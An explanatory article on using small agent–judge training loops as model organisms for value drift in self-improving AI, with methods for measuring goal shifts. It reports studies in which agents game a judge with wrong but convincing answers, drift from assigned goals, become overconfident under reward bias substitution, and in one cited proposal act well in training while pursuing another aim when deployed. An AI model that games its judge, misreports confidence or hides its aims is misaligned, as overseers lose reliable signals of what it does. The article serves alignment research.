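# Designing agent–judge experiments as model organisms of value drift under self-improvement

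## How an agent–judge loop works and why it is used as a model organism

An agent–judge experiment is a small training run in which one language model writes answers, a second model scores them, and the scores determine what the first model learns from next. The model being trained is the *agent*, known as the policy in reinforcement learning papers. The scoring model is the *judge*, which can be a separate system or a copy of the agent. One pass of answering, scoring and updating is a *round*. Researchers run from two to a few hundred rounds, usually on models far smaller than commercial ones, and test along the way how the agent behaves on prompts not used in training.

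AI developers now do something similar when building real systems, using models to write, filter and rank much of the material on which later models train. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on the subject and takes its framing from an essay by the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude reportedly wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026. If this continues, the preferences of a future system will depend partly on what earlier systems rewarded. The worry is *value drift*, a lasting change in one direction in what a model favours, beyond what noise or a loss of ability can explain. A small agent–judge loop lets researchers look for this drift where mistakes do little harm.

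### One round

The experiment in *Value Dynamics* (2026), a write-up on the forum LessWrong, is a good template because its rounds are simple. Its agents are open models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, some of which had extra training beforehand that made them choose risky gambles. The numbers below are only illustrative.

The prompt offers a choice between $50 now and a coin toss for $120 or nothing. The agent answers six times, and the answers differ because it samples its words at random. Each answer has a value score, which is 1 if it picks the toss and 0 if it takes the $50. The judge, whose instructions mention only helpfulness, rates each answer out of ten.

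| Answer | What it does | Value score | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the $50, with careful reasons | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | Tosses the coin, brief and confident | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | Takes the $50, hedges a lot | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Takes the $50, in one line | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | Tosses the coin, works out that the toss is worth $60 on average | 1 | 9 |
| 6 | Takes the $50, ignores half the question | 0 | 4 |

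The rule is to keep the best two, so answers 5 and 2 go into the training set. They are the only two of the six candidates that gamble. (In *Value Dynamics*, the judge compares each candidate with an alternative answer and keeps the two it prefers, which has much the same effect.)

One prompt is weak evidence, so the experimenter repeats this with, say, 100 prompts. Of the 600 answers the agent gives, 200 (33%) choose the gamble. The judge keeps 200 of the 600, and 90 of those it keeps (45%) choose the gamble. The experimenter trains the agent on the answers the judge kept, then tests it on a separate set of prompts. Suppose it now gambles 43% of the time, up from 33%. Round two then starts with candidate answers that already choose the gamble more often.

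The judge's instructions didn't mention risk. Perhaps the answers that favored gambling happened to be the ones that included arithmetic, and the judge rewards arithmetic. A different judge might have lowered the measured level of risk-taking.

### From scores to a changed agent

The update can take several forms, and the same six marks teach the agent different things under each.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) on selected answers trains the agent to imitate the answers that were kept. The agent becomes more likely to write answers like 5 and 2, and the other four are discarded. Meta trained its largest *Llama 2* (2023) chat model partly this way. The team sampled several answers per prompt from the latest version, picked the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned on it.

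*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) works on pairs. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, minimise

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the agent, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a fixed reference model (often the agent as it stood before the update), $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a setting for how tightly the update holds the agent to the reference. In effect the preferred answer becomes likelier and the rejected one less likely, both relative to the reference. If the experimenter pairs best with worst, answer 5 goes up and answer 6 goes down.

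*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses every answer. It turns each mark $r_i$ into an advantage,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

and pushes the agent toward answers with a positive advantage and away from the rest. The six marks have a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1.71, so answer 5 gets +1.46 and answer 6 gets −1.46. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, an answer's advantage depends entirely on its peers, which is why GRPO often runs with many samples per prompt; the DeepSeek team drew 64.

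GRPO slightly reinforces Answer 1, the well-argued case for taking the money (+0.29), while SFT on the best two answers discards it. A drift result from one kind of update may therefore not carry over to another. The *Value Dynamics* runs all used SFT, and a comparison with the other two kinds of update is still planned.

### What changes between rounds

In the simplest loop, the agent is trained against a *frozen judge*, which stays fixed for the whole run. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GRPO to train agents of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem and a judge that never saw the correct solution. Over 150 steps with one 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller agent's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91, while the agent's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. The main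 reason to freeze the judge is that such changes can then be attributed entirely to the agent, which in this case had learned to produce wrong answers that read well.

Even in a loop with no judge, the experimenter must choose what the agent inherits from earlier rounds. Each round can continue from the last round's weights, or it can restart from the original model so that only the new training text carries over. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tried both. They seeded models with traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism and trained each generation on its predecessor's output. They used no judge model; in the DPO version, they treated the newer model's answers as preferred over the original model's. Traits could reliably grow from cycle to cycle when training continued from the previous weights, but the growth mostly disappeared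 when every cycle restarted from the original model. Two papers that each report "ten rounds" may therefore describe quite different experiments.

In a second family of loops, the judge learns too, which makes it a *co-trained judge*. The DeepSeek team tried a version of GRPO that kept retraining a separate reward model on the agent's latest answers, mixed with 10% of older data. They reasoned that an old reward model might no longer be good enough to supervise a changed agent. The best-known example of a co-trained judge uses one set of weights for both roles.

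*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) is the usual historical starting point. Chen and colleagues call its system the first widely noted instance of a genuinely recursive training loop. The model was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, trained in three rounds. The first round was ordinary SFT on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading an answer. The model judged its own answers only in the second and third rounds. It wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each one three times, from 0 to 5, against a written rubric. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a DPO pair. This produced 3,964 pairs for round two and 6,942 for round three.

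The model's answers improved. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instruction following, rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then to 20.44%. Its grades also came to match human rankings more closely. Yuan and colleagues measured quality but not values, so their results leave open whether the model also became, say, more flattering or more cautious. It had some room to change in these ways, because the rubric's fourth point went to answers "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", and the model applied that standard to its own answers for two rounds in a row.

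A co-trained judge also makes the scores harder to interpret. A 4 out of 5 in round three comes from a different version of the judge than a 4 in round one, so a rising average can mean better answers or a more lenient judge.

Other loops change the prompt or the *scaffold* (the instructions, tools, memory and control code around a model) but not the weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the systems in Chen and colleagues' survey, keeps an archive of modifications that a coding agent has made to itself and tests them on programming benchmarks. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. People can at least inspect the changes in these loops, because they are made in text and code. But a bad edit persists, and in a shared library of skills it can spread to other agents.

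In the most extreme case, the loop changes the training procedure itself. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the whole post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds over several weeks with no human in the loop. It proposed changes to data and recipe, launched the runs and decided what to keep, and it finished 8th of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. Partway through, it detected that its development metric was climbing without any gain in external performance, and it began to count high values of that metric against a candidate. The safety of this kind of loop is the hardest to reason about. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a revised improvement mechanism may have different preferences or laxer acceptance criteria, so any guarantee about the old one needs checking again.

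### How closed the loop is

Chen and colleagues also sort systems by who validates the improvement. With a *human in the loop*, a person reviews each change. With a *human on the loop*, the signal is automatic, but people audit the outcome and decide whether to deploy. In a *closed loop*, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements with no human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers fall in the human-on-the-loop group.

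Agent–judge experiments mostly belong there as well. Nobody reads the 200 kept answers before training starts, but a person chose the judge, the prompts and the number of rounds, and can stop the run at any point. With a frozen judge, the loop is what the survey calls bounded self-refinement, meaning improvement against a fixed external evaluator. Open-ended self-improvement would also rewrite the criteria, leaving no fixed external standard. Co-training the judge for two rounds under a rubric that people wrote moves the loop only slightly in that direction. Even in A-Evolve-Training, people set the objective and the search space.

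"Self-improvement" therefore overstates what most of this work does. In a second survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that improvement is recursive only when gains make the system better at producing further gains, and that repeated optimization alone does not establish this. They find some cases of recursive improvement in limited settings, but no evidence yet of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

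### Why "model organism"

Biologists study human disease in fruit flies and mice, which are cheap, breed fast and can carry a chosen mutation. Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues (2023), in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, borrowed the term for "in vitro demonstrations of the kinds of failures that might pose existential threats". A model organism in this sense is an AI model that researchers deliberately give a property of concern so they can study that property under controlled conditions. Their leading example was a model that behaves well in training to pursue a different aim once deployed. They argued that without even a toy example of such a failure, researchers are guessing at its causes and remedies. Researchers can also test detection methods on a model organism, because they know which property they gave it.

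The proposal grades demonstrations by realism. At the lowest level, a model shows the behaviour when someone explicitly trains or prompts it to. At the next levels, the behaviour appears under specially favourable conditions, then under normal training, and finally even though the developers trained against it. Agent–judge loops fit this scale a little awkwardly. The taste for gambling in *Value Dynamics* belongs at the lowest level because the experimenter put it there, but the experimenter doesn't know in advance what the loop will do to that taste over rounds in which the judge picks the data. The experimenter can also plant a property in the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an environment that injects known biases into the reward and then locates the step at which the agent starts to exploit them.

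Not everyone would use the term this broadly. In the Alignment Forum comments on the 2023 proposal, one researcher wanted to reserve it for catastrophic failures, such as deceiving the training process or seizing the reward channel, while another also included models that merely do what looks good to an overseer. A 4-billion-parameter model that prefers coin tosses fits only the broader definition.

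Pope, working with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, set out the question behind the small loops before most of the experiments, in a 2023 agenda called "supervising AIs improving AIs". They tentatively held that AI systems improving their own training data posed more risk than AI systems improving algorithms, because a model's behaviour comes mostly from its data. In one of their examples, a model with a slight bias against some group of people filters "factually implausible" texts out of the next model's training set. It removes a few too many favourable texts about the group, so the next model is a little more biased, and that model then filters the data for its successor. One of their aims was to find ways to prevent value drift over many such rounds.

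A small loop lets an experimenter test this. The experimenter takes an agent with a known value score, a judge with known preferences and a particular update, then measures whether the value holds, settles at a new level or keeps moving, and whether the first round or two could have predicted the outcome. If the same relation between starting conditions and outcome appears across model families and sizes, it can help predict what happens in a large system that selects its own training data, though researchers disagree about how much it helps. Theory does not yet settle what happens in large systems either. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* reviews formal results on goal preservation, but these hold under stated conditions for idealised agents. It remains open which results still hold when language models revise and reuse their own methods of improvement over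 long runs of updates.

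## Defining and measuring a shift in goals

In the gambling example, the agent chose the coin toss on 33% of the test prompts before training and on 43% afterwards. The obvious reading is that it now likes risk more. But the rise could also come from the luck of one training run, or from damage to the agent's arithmetic. To keep these apart, a change in a value score should count as value drift only if it meets five conditions:

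- The score moves in one direction and doesn't just scatter.
- The change lasts into later rounds, and into fresh conversations that contain nothing from training.
- It appears on held-out prompts, including some that look unlike the training prompts.
- It is larger than the difference between repeated runs of the same experiment.
- A change in ability or style does not explain it.

It is easy to underestimate how much results vary between training runs. With 200 test prompts and one answer to each, the standard error of the difference between 33% and 43% is about 4.8 points, so the rise is roughly two standard errors. But that standard error covers only the chance variation in the test. A second training run with a different random seed might have ended at 37% or 48%. To measure this variation, the experimenter has to repeat the whole loop several times, ideally alongside control runs that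 keep answers at random instead of by the judge's marks. A 10-point rise stands out if the control runs vary around 33% with a standard deviation of 4 points, but not if their standard deviation is 8 points. A fixed cut-off, such as 15 points, is hard to interpret until the experimenter has measured this variation.

### Hard cases

If an agent gets worse at arithmetic, much as Wang's smaller agent did at mathematics problems, the loss can look like a change of values. For example, if 59% of its answers to the gambling prompts become blind guesses, its rate of choosing the toss rises from 33% to 43%, because guessing pulls any rate toward 50%. A gain in ability can also look like a change of values. The toss is worth more on average than the $50, so an agent that learns to do the calculation will choose the toss more often, even if it likes risk no more than before.

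Testing the agent on worse and better bets separates these explanations. The illustrative percentages below give the share of prompts on which the agent tosses the coin instead of taking $50.

| Prize if the toss wins | Average worth | At the start | Likes risk more | Calculates better | Guesses more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $40 | 10% | 15% | 5% | 34% |
| $120 | $60 | 33% | 43% | 43% | 43% |
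| $300 | $150 | 80% | 86% | 90% | 62% |

The three agents look the same when tested with the $120 prize alone, but only the one with a stronger taste for risk takes all three bets more often. The test can still fail, because an agent that stopped counting the chance of winning nothing would also take all three more often. The experimenter should therefore also ask the agent what each bet is worth on average, and repeat the offers with that average already worked out.

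An agent can change its style without changing its values. If its answers gain headings and an enthusiastic opening but it takes the $50 as often as before, its attitude to risk hasn't changed. Scoring the choices themselves will show this. A score based on another model's impression of how cautious the answers sound may not, because that model can react to the tone. One remedy is to have a further model rewrite old and new answers in the same plain style before scoring. But sometimes style is part of the value being studied. If that value is honesty about uncertainty, for example, a more confident tone matters a great deal. The experimenter has to decide which features count before the run, because afterwards almost any change can be interpreted as a change in either style or values.

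An agent can also state the same values but act differently. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, reran the simulation with newer models. In one of their tests, an older model, GPT-4o-mini, pursued low emissions as a temporary goal for 32 steps, then continued for ten more when it should have returned to profit. Newer models then took over, with its messages still in view. Most of them identified the profit goal correctly and put new money into profitable stocks, but kept the low-emission stocks they should have sold.

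Menon and colleagues count this as drift, partly because the same models had recovered fully in other settings and so were able to do it. That is a sensible check of ability, and the definition above is based on behaviour. They also found that GPT-5-mini strayed from the goal under a vaguer prompt but followed it consistently once the prompt stated that the whole budget, including stocks already held, had to serve the goal, so some apparent drift is just misunderstanding. None of this meets the condition that the change must last, because the goal came from a prompt and the models' weights never changed. The trading experiments are useful to agent–judge work mainly for their scoring methods.

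### Scoring behaviour against the starting model

The most direct measure compares the agent with its own starting point. Write $v_k(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ on value $k$, $\pi_0$ for the starting model, $\pi_t$ for the agent after round $t$, and $H$ for the set of held-out prompts. The shift is

$$D_k(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim H,\; y \sim \pi_t}\big[v_k(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim H,\; y \sim \pi_0}\big[v_k(x,y)\big],$$

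which in the gambling example is 0.43 − 0.33 = 0.10.

Choosing $H$ and $v_k$ is harder than writing the formula. Multiple-choice gambles are easy to score, but *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) argues that multiple-choice formats and prompts that mention the value being tested are poor at catching gaps between values and actions in open-ended dialogue. A better test set would include requests that don't mention risk, such as one for help with a savings plan. A person or a grading model would have to score those answers, and the grader should not be the judge that supplied the training signal.

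The starting model also matters. *Value Drifts* (2025), which traces how models acquire values during post-training, finds that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values and that preference optimization on widely used datasets then barely changes them. Preference optimization did override the earlier values when the data was synthetic and the preferred and rejected answers differed sharply in values. So if an agent–judge run with DPO shows no drift, the agent's values may be robust, or the training pairs may have differed too little in the value being measured.

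Arike and colleagues offer a more elaborate version of the behavioural score. They run each model twice, once under pressure to abandon its goal and once without. Let $\phi$ be the share of the available money that the model puts into stocks that serve its goal, with $\phi_b$ for the baseline run and $\phi_e$ for the run under pressure. Then

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

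A model that invests 80% in line with its goal in the baseline run and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. A companion score covers inaction. It compares the share of the final portfolio still in stocks that served a temporary goal, $\psi$, between the two runs:

$$GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\; \psi_e - \psi_b).$$

The second score would detect an agent that buys correctly but never sells. The equivalent in an agent–judge loop would be a score on prompts where acting on a value means objecting or declining, since an agent can keep making the right choices when asked but stop making them unprompted.

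The zero cut-off in both formulas biases the average score upward. Arike and colleagues use it because they care only about movement away from the assigned goal. They average the results over 20 random seeds, but they apply the cut-off to each pair of runs first, so negative differences caused by noise become zero and no longer offset the positive ones. If the difference between two runs of a perfectly steady model has a standard deviation of 0.10, the model's average score will be about 0.04 instead of zero. An agent–judge experiment should keep the sign of each difference, because the direction of the shift is part of the question.

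Menon and colleagues changed the measure in a way that suits repeated rounds. Their score at step $t$ is

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B^{(t)}_{\text{goal}} - B^{(t)}_{\text{other}}}{B^{(t)}_{\text{total}}}\right),$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ and $B_{\text{other}}$ are the amounts in stocks that serve the assigned goal and the competing one. When the agent has invested everything, this is just the misaligned share of the portfolio. The earlier score summed investments over the whole run, so an early lapse stayed in it to the end. This one looks only at the current portfolio, and an agent that corrects itself can return to zero. It has no baseline, however. A model that always kept 20% in the wrong stocks would score 0.2 without having drifted at all. For a loop, the best combination is probably a fresh measurement every round, as Menon and colleagues do, minus the starting model's score,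 as in Arike's version.

They also built a hospital triage simulation in which the agent ranks patients. They measure drift as the number of patient pairs in the wrong order divided by the number of possible wrong pairs. This measure would suit values that show up as priorities, such as how an agent ranks honesty against politeness when they conflict.

All four models that Arike and colleagues tested in 2025 drifted to some degree. With a plain instruction to maximise profit and pressure the other way, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The newer models in the 2026 study showed almost no drift over 30 steps of similar pressure. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, two of them, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, generally moved further in the same direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted drift in all the tests. Testing these models only from a clean start would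 have missed this, so a loop in which agents read their predecessors' transcripts should include both kinds of test.

### Distances between output distributions

Another approach skips the choice of values and measures how far the agent's whole distribution of answers has moved. The usual formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_t}\left[\log \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right],$$

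which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. It can pick up changes that nobody thought to test for. But it has no direction, and it weighs changes by how much they alter probabilities, which has little to do with how much they matter. If the agent goes from 33% gambling to 43% and nothing else about its answers changes, the divergence is about 0.02. If it starts opening 90% of its answers with "Certainly", up from 10%, and nothing else changes, the divergence is about 1.76, some 80 times larger.

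*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), a framework for monitoring self-improving systems, is the most elaborate attempt to turn distances of this kind into a measure of goals. Its Goal Drift Index is a weighted sum of four distances between a model's first answer to a task and its current one, and a run stops if the index exceeds 0.44.

| Component | Weight | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
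| Semantic | 0.38 | Embeddings of the two answers (lists of numbers that represent meaning) |
| Distributional | 0.29 | Sets of recent embeddings, by the Wasserstein distance |
| Structural | 0.21 | Features such as length and number of lines, as a proportional change with a cap of 1 |
| Lexical | 0.12 | Word frequencies, by the Jensen–Shannon divergence |

Sahoo and colleagues ran the framework for up to 20 cycles on 189 tasks, 63 each in programming, truthfulness and mathematics, using the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Quality rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35, and they conclude that self-improvement can preserve alignment under such safeguards.

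It's doubtful that the index measures goals, because all four of its components compare text. If a revised mathematics solution doubles in length, line count and every other structural feature, the structural term alone adds 0.21 to the index, nearly half the threshold, even if the revision only shows more working. Changing "take the $50" to "take the coin toss" at the end of an otherwise identical answer would barely change the index. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights to human labels of which answers had drifted, so the index should respond more to changes that people recognise as drift. But fitting can only adjust the weights of the four text distances, and it used just 54 calibration observations.

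In their truthfulness tasks, the average index was 0.354, well below the threshold, but a separate set of rule checks found 170 violations in the same tasks, including 91 fabrications and 48 cases of overconfidence. The fabrication count is better evidence than the index of whether the model stayed honest, though a claim of drift would also need the fabrication rate in the first cycle.

The cycles also appear to change the model's answers but not its weights. The paper's notation has a new model in each cycle, but Sahoo and colleagues describe no weight update. Their procedure feeds the evaluation of the last answer back as an "improvement prompt", and even the penalties for breaking rules are text in that prompt. If so, a fresh conversation would start from the same Qwen3-8B, and the experiment can't show or rule out a lasting change of values.

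The paper also gives two incompatible figures for the share of tasks that converged, meaning that quality stopped changing before the cycle limit. One passage gives 27.5% and another 91.5%, both with the count "173 of 189". That count equals 91.5%, and the summary table gives a similar 91.0%. But a figure caption says 72.5% of tasks failed to converge, which matches the lower figure. The paper's total of 3,780 cycles also fits the lower figure better, since it is exactly 189 times 20. If 173 tasks had stopped after 8.2 cycles on average, the total would be closer to 1,700. The convergence results are best not used until this discrepancy is resolved.

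Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index measures divergence from a baseline, and that low drift from a bad baseline would be a poor sign. A text distance is still useful as an alarm because it takes little compute, requires no list of values, and can flag the answers that a person should read.

### Stated values

A third family of measures relies on what the model says it values, or on values found in what it writes about itself. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six commercial models tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each run started from an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared it was finished. There were 54 runs, three for each model under each of three conditions: no assigned goal, a request to make itself happier,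 and a request to make itself better.

Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model, from the first prompt to the last. Most runs were limited to 20 versions, but the shared terms also persisted in a GPT-4o run that Stroganov let continue to 101. No model wrote itself a value oriented toward deception or power-seeking.

To compare sets of value words $A$ and $B$ from two prompts, Stroganov used the Jaccard overlap,

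$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical sets. The final prompts from runs of the same model had an average overlap of 0.59, against 0.48 for different models. That is some evidence that each model returns to its own favourite values, though the gap is modest.

The stability is also less complete than the headline finding suggests. In 22 of the 54 runs, a prompt dropped at least one of four core families of value words (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) that an earlier version had contained. Some of these drops were only the result of compression. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." A keyword count records that helpfulness and uncertainty were lost, but Sonnet's own tests found no loss of capability compared with a 50-word version.

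The long GPT-4o run has the opposite problem, because the prompt's text changed without a detectable change in behaviour. GPT-4o kept replacing about 30% of the distinct words in its prompt and describing each version as a significant advance. Stroganov sampled 20 of these steps and generated answers to the same question under the old and new prompts. GPT-4o then judged the answers blind, in both orders. In all 20 cases its preference flipped with the order, so it could not reliably tell them apart. The 101 versions are a weak test of whether values survive self-modification, because the modifications seem to have had so little effect. However, the audit compared only neighbouring versions, and small changes could still have added up between the first and the last.

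Stroganov acknowledges that the study's main limitation is that it measured stability in the text of the prompts, not in the models' later behavior. Other work suggests that this matters. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested ten models on 3,000 everyday dilemmas and found that their choices only weakly matched the values they reported on a questionnaire. Arike and colleagues chose stock trading partly because buying and selling can be scored without relying on what models report about their own motives.

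An agent's own account of its values can't replace the behavioural score. It's still worth asking for one in every round, because this takes almost no extra work and a growing gap between the values the agent states and those it acts on would be an important finding.

### Distances between reward functions

The fourth family treats a goal as a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and measures how far apart two such rules are. This is useful because agents with different goals can behave the same way. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C to B. The agent chooses A, the user's favourite, whenever it is available, but when A is unavailable it chooses C, the user's least preferred option.

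Subtracting one reward function from the other doesn't work as a measure of how far goals have shifted. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward function by 1,000 leaves the preferences it encodes unchanged but puts it far from the original by ordinary distance. By the same measure, a reward function and its opposite are very close if all their values are tiny.

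Gleave and colleagues' solution, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), works in two stages. It first removes *potential shaping*, a kind of bonus that the agent collects on reaching a state and pays back on leaving it, and which therefore never changes the best course of action. For a step from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, with future rewards discounted by $\gamma$, the standardised reward is

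$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. EPIC then correlates the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of steps and turns the correlation $\rho$ into a distance between 0 and 1:

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Technically this is a *pseudometric*, since two reward functions that assign different numbers can be at distance zero. This is desirable when the two functions represent the same preferences.

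In an agent–judge loop this becomes much simpler, because the agent gives one answer and the exchange ends. Potential shaping then amounts to adding a constant to every mark for a given prompt, so subtracting each prompt's average mark before correlating is enough. The judge marked the six answers to the $50 question 7, 8, 5, 6, 9 and 4. If a co-trained judge has become more lenient by round three and gives each answer one point more, the distance between the two judges is zero. If it has instead turned against gambling and takes three points off answers 2 and 5, the marks become 7, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 4, their correlation with the original marks is 0.56, and the distance is 0.47. An experimenter who saves a fixed set of answers and has every version of the judge mark them can therefore use the distance to tell a judge with new preferences from one that has only become more lenient.

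Skalse and colleagues wanted stronger guarantees. They call a distance *sound* if a small value ensures that acting on one reward function can never cost much under the other. With $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average total reward of policy $\pi$ under the two functions, this means there is a constant $U$ such that whenever $J_2(\pi_2) \geq J_2(\pi_1)$,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\leq\; U \cdot \Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big) \cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

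In words, if the second reward function favours a switch from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$, the loss under the first is at most proportional to the distance. A *complete* distance also gives a guarantee in the other direction, so that a large value means some such switch really would be costly. They prove that their own family of distances, STARC, has both properties. EPIC is not sound in this sense, although it does limit a different measure of loss. A STARC distance is

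$$d(R_1,R_2) = m\!\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\; \frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right),$$

where $c$ removes differences that never affect the ranking of policies, $n$ measures size so that scale drops out, and $m$ is an ordinary distance. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, against 0.778 for EPIC.

Estimates of these distances from samples can be inaccurate. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function with a shaped version of itself. The true distance was zero, but the estimate was about 0.90, compared with 1.71 for the exact opposite reward. The reward functions were ranked correctly, but an alarm threshold of 0.5 would have produced a false alarm. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises another objection to EPIC, which is that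 it evaluates learned rewards on steps unlike those in their training data, where their values are unreliable. A language-model judge would have the same problem when marking answers unlike any it has seen.

A more basic obstacle to using these distances on the agent is that, unlike a judge, it produces answers rather than scores, and many different reward functions would lead to the same answers. If training has a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ and the agent has fully reached the optimum, the reward that explains its behaviour is $\beta \log\big(\pi_t(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, plus a constant for each prompt. But this contains the same probability ratio as the KL divergence, so a habit of opening with "Certainly" would show up as a strong new goal. For now, reward distances are most useful for tracking a co-trained judge, and measuring the agent's goals still requires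 behavioural scores.

### Why one value is not enough

An experiment that tracks only one value can miss the change that matters. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show how this happens. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a fixed reward model, which in effect is a frozen judge. Reward models tend to favour long answers, so they subtracted a penalty for length:

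$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R_{\text{judge}}(x,y) - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100}.$$

The experiment used $\lambda$ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. As the penalty increased, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. With no penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty was the cause. A likely mechanism is that an agent under pressure to be brief drops its caveats to save words, and reward models tend to score the resulting confident answers highly.

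By the definition above, lost ability can't be the full explanation, because an agent that merely knew less and was honest about it would have become less confident. The experiment also shows that an ability check can miss lost ability. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, didn't change, so an experimenter who relied on them would have concluded that the model's abilities were intact.

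Lamparth and colleagues call this *bias substitution*, and they prove that evaluating a correction to the judge on a fixed set of answers can never detect it. They construct four cases that look identical on that set, even to someone who knows the true reward of every answer, and that differ only in the starting model. After training, one is a clean success, one improves the true reward but shifts some pressure onto another bias, one is a harmful substitution, and one is an overcorrection. Reward distances on a fixed set of answers cannot reveal substitution either. An experimenter can detect it by training the agent, or at least letting the corrected judge pick the best of many answers, and then measuring several features of the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published bias corrections, and none included enough information to show that a bias had disappeared rather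 than been replaced by another.

In each round of an agent–judge loop, the experimenter scores the value under study and others that the same pressure might plausibly move. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using at least two different starting models. To put the values on a common scale, the experimenter can divide each shift $D_k(t)$ by its standard deviation across the control runs.

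A larger panel of values produces more false alarms. With 12 independent values and a 5% chance of a false positive on each, there is a 46% chance that at least one will appear to drift when none has. The experimenter should therefore name the main value in advance and demand stronger evidence for the rest, with a false-positive rate of about 0.4% per value to keep the overall risk near 5%. No panel can cover everything, so a clean result shows only "no substitution within the measured panel", as Lamparth and colleagues put it, and the pressure may have moved to something nobody measured.

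## Predicting drift from what the judge selects

Scoring a panel of values in every round shows what has changed only after training. *Value Dynamics*, the source of the gambling example, tries to forecast the change from measurements in the first round. It is a small project that one person completed in five weeks. The researcher gave the agents, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, either the taste for gambling or a tendency to produce insecure code. The loops followed the steps of the gambling example, with two of six answers kept per prompt, but differed in the judge, the source of the candidates and the alternative answers the judge compared them with.

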